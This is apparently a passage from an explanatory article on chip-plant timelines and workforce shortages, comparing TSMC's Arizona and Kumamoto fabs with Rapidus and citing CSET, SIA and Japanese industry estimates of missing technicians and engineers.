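Rapidus received EUV equipment 15 months after construction began, while TSMC took about 20 months to bring its first machines into Arizona. But TSMC then reached volume production there in two years, and Rapidus plans to take about three and is already behind. Rapidus has spent most of the time since delivery trying to get a process working that no factory had ever run.

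### Permits or skills?

C. C. Wei, who succeeded Liu as chairman in 2024, put more weight on regulation. He said in January 2025 that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. TSMC had to spend $35 million helping to write some 18,000 rules because the local authorities had none for such a plant.

National averages support him in part. In a 2021 study for Georgetown University's CSET, John VerWey calculated that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 736 days in the United States, 654 in Taiwan and 584 in Japan. American plants therefore took 26 percent longer than Japanese ones. At that ratio, a plant that took 32 months to build in Kumamoto would take about 40 in the United States. Arizona took 44, so about eight of its 12 extra months match the usual gap between the two countries, and the more complex process could easily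 explain the rest.

However, the averages do not separate the effects of permits and labour, since a country that builds few fabs has both inexperienced officials and inexperienced pipefitters. Liu's account also concerns construction workers more than process engineers. Arizona's delay is therefore little evidence of how long it takes to learn to make chips, as the objection holds, but skills still mattered. The plant was short of workers who connect the machines, because that job hardly exists where nobody builds fabs.

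### How long training takes

Training times differ widely between jobs. Arizona's Maricopa community colleges teach a ten-day introductory course for technicians, which prepares people for a first job but not to diagnose a faulty machine. TSMC's American engineers needed a year or more of training in Taiwan after their degrees. The Chinese investor Yang Lei estimated that a competent chip engineer needs at least five years of training, but that estimate counts from the start of a career, so it does not conflict with the shorter times.

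The best-known American forecast, a 2023 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics, projects that the industry will add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and that 67,000 of them will go unfilled at current graduation rates.

| Workers missing by 2030 | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians, mostly with certificates or two-year degrees | 39% | 26,000 |
| Engineers and computer scientists with four-year degrees | 35% | 23,000 |
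| Engineers with master's degrees or doctorates | 26% | 17,000 |

The association lobbies for public training money and easier immigration, so its total may be too high. It is also much smaller than the shortage of about 200,000 that Chinese reports usually give. In 2022 Japan's electronics industry association told the government that eight large chipmakers would need about 35,000 more workers over ten years. METI's committee paper also lists shortages of researchers and factory staff among the obstacles to investment, and describes the shortage of chip designers as the most urgent.

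Community colleges can train more technicians within a couple of years, but graduate engineers take longer and finish their training in a running fab. In 2025 Japan's only 2 nm line was the pilot line in Chitose, so Rapidus has to train its engineers on the same machines it is still using to develop the process.
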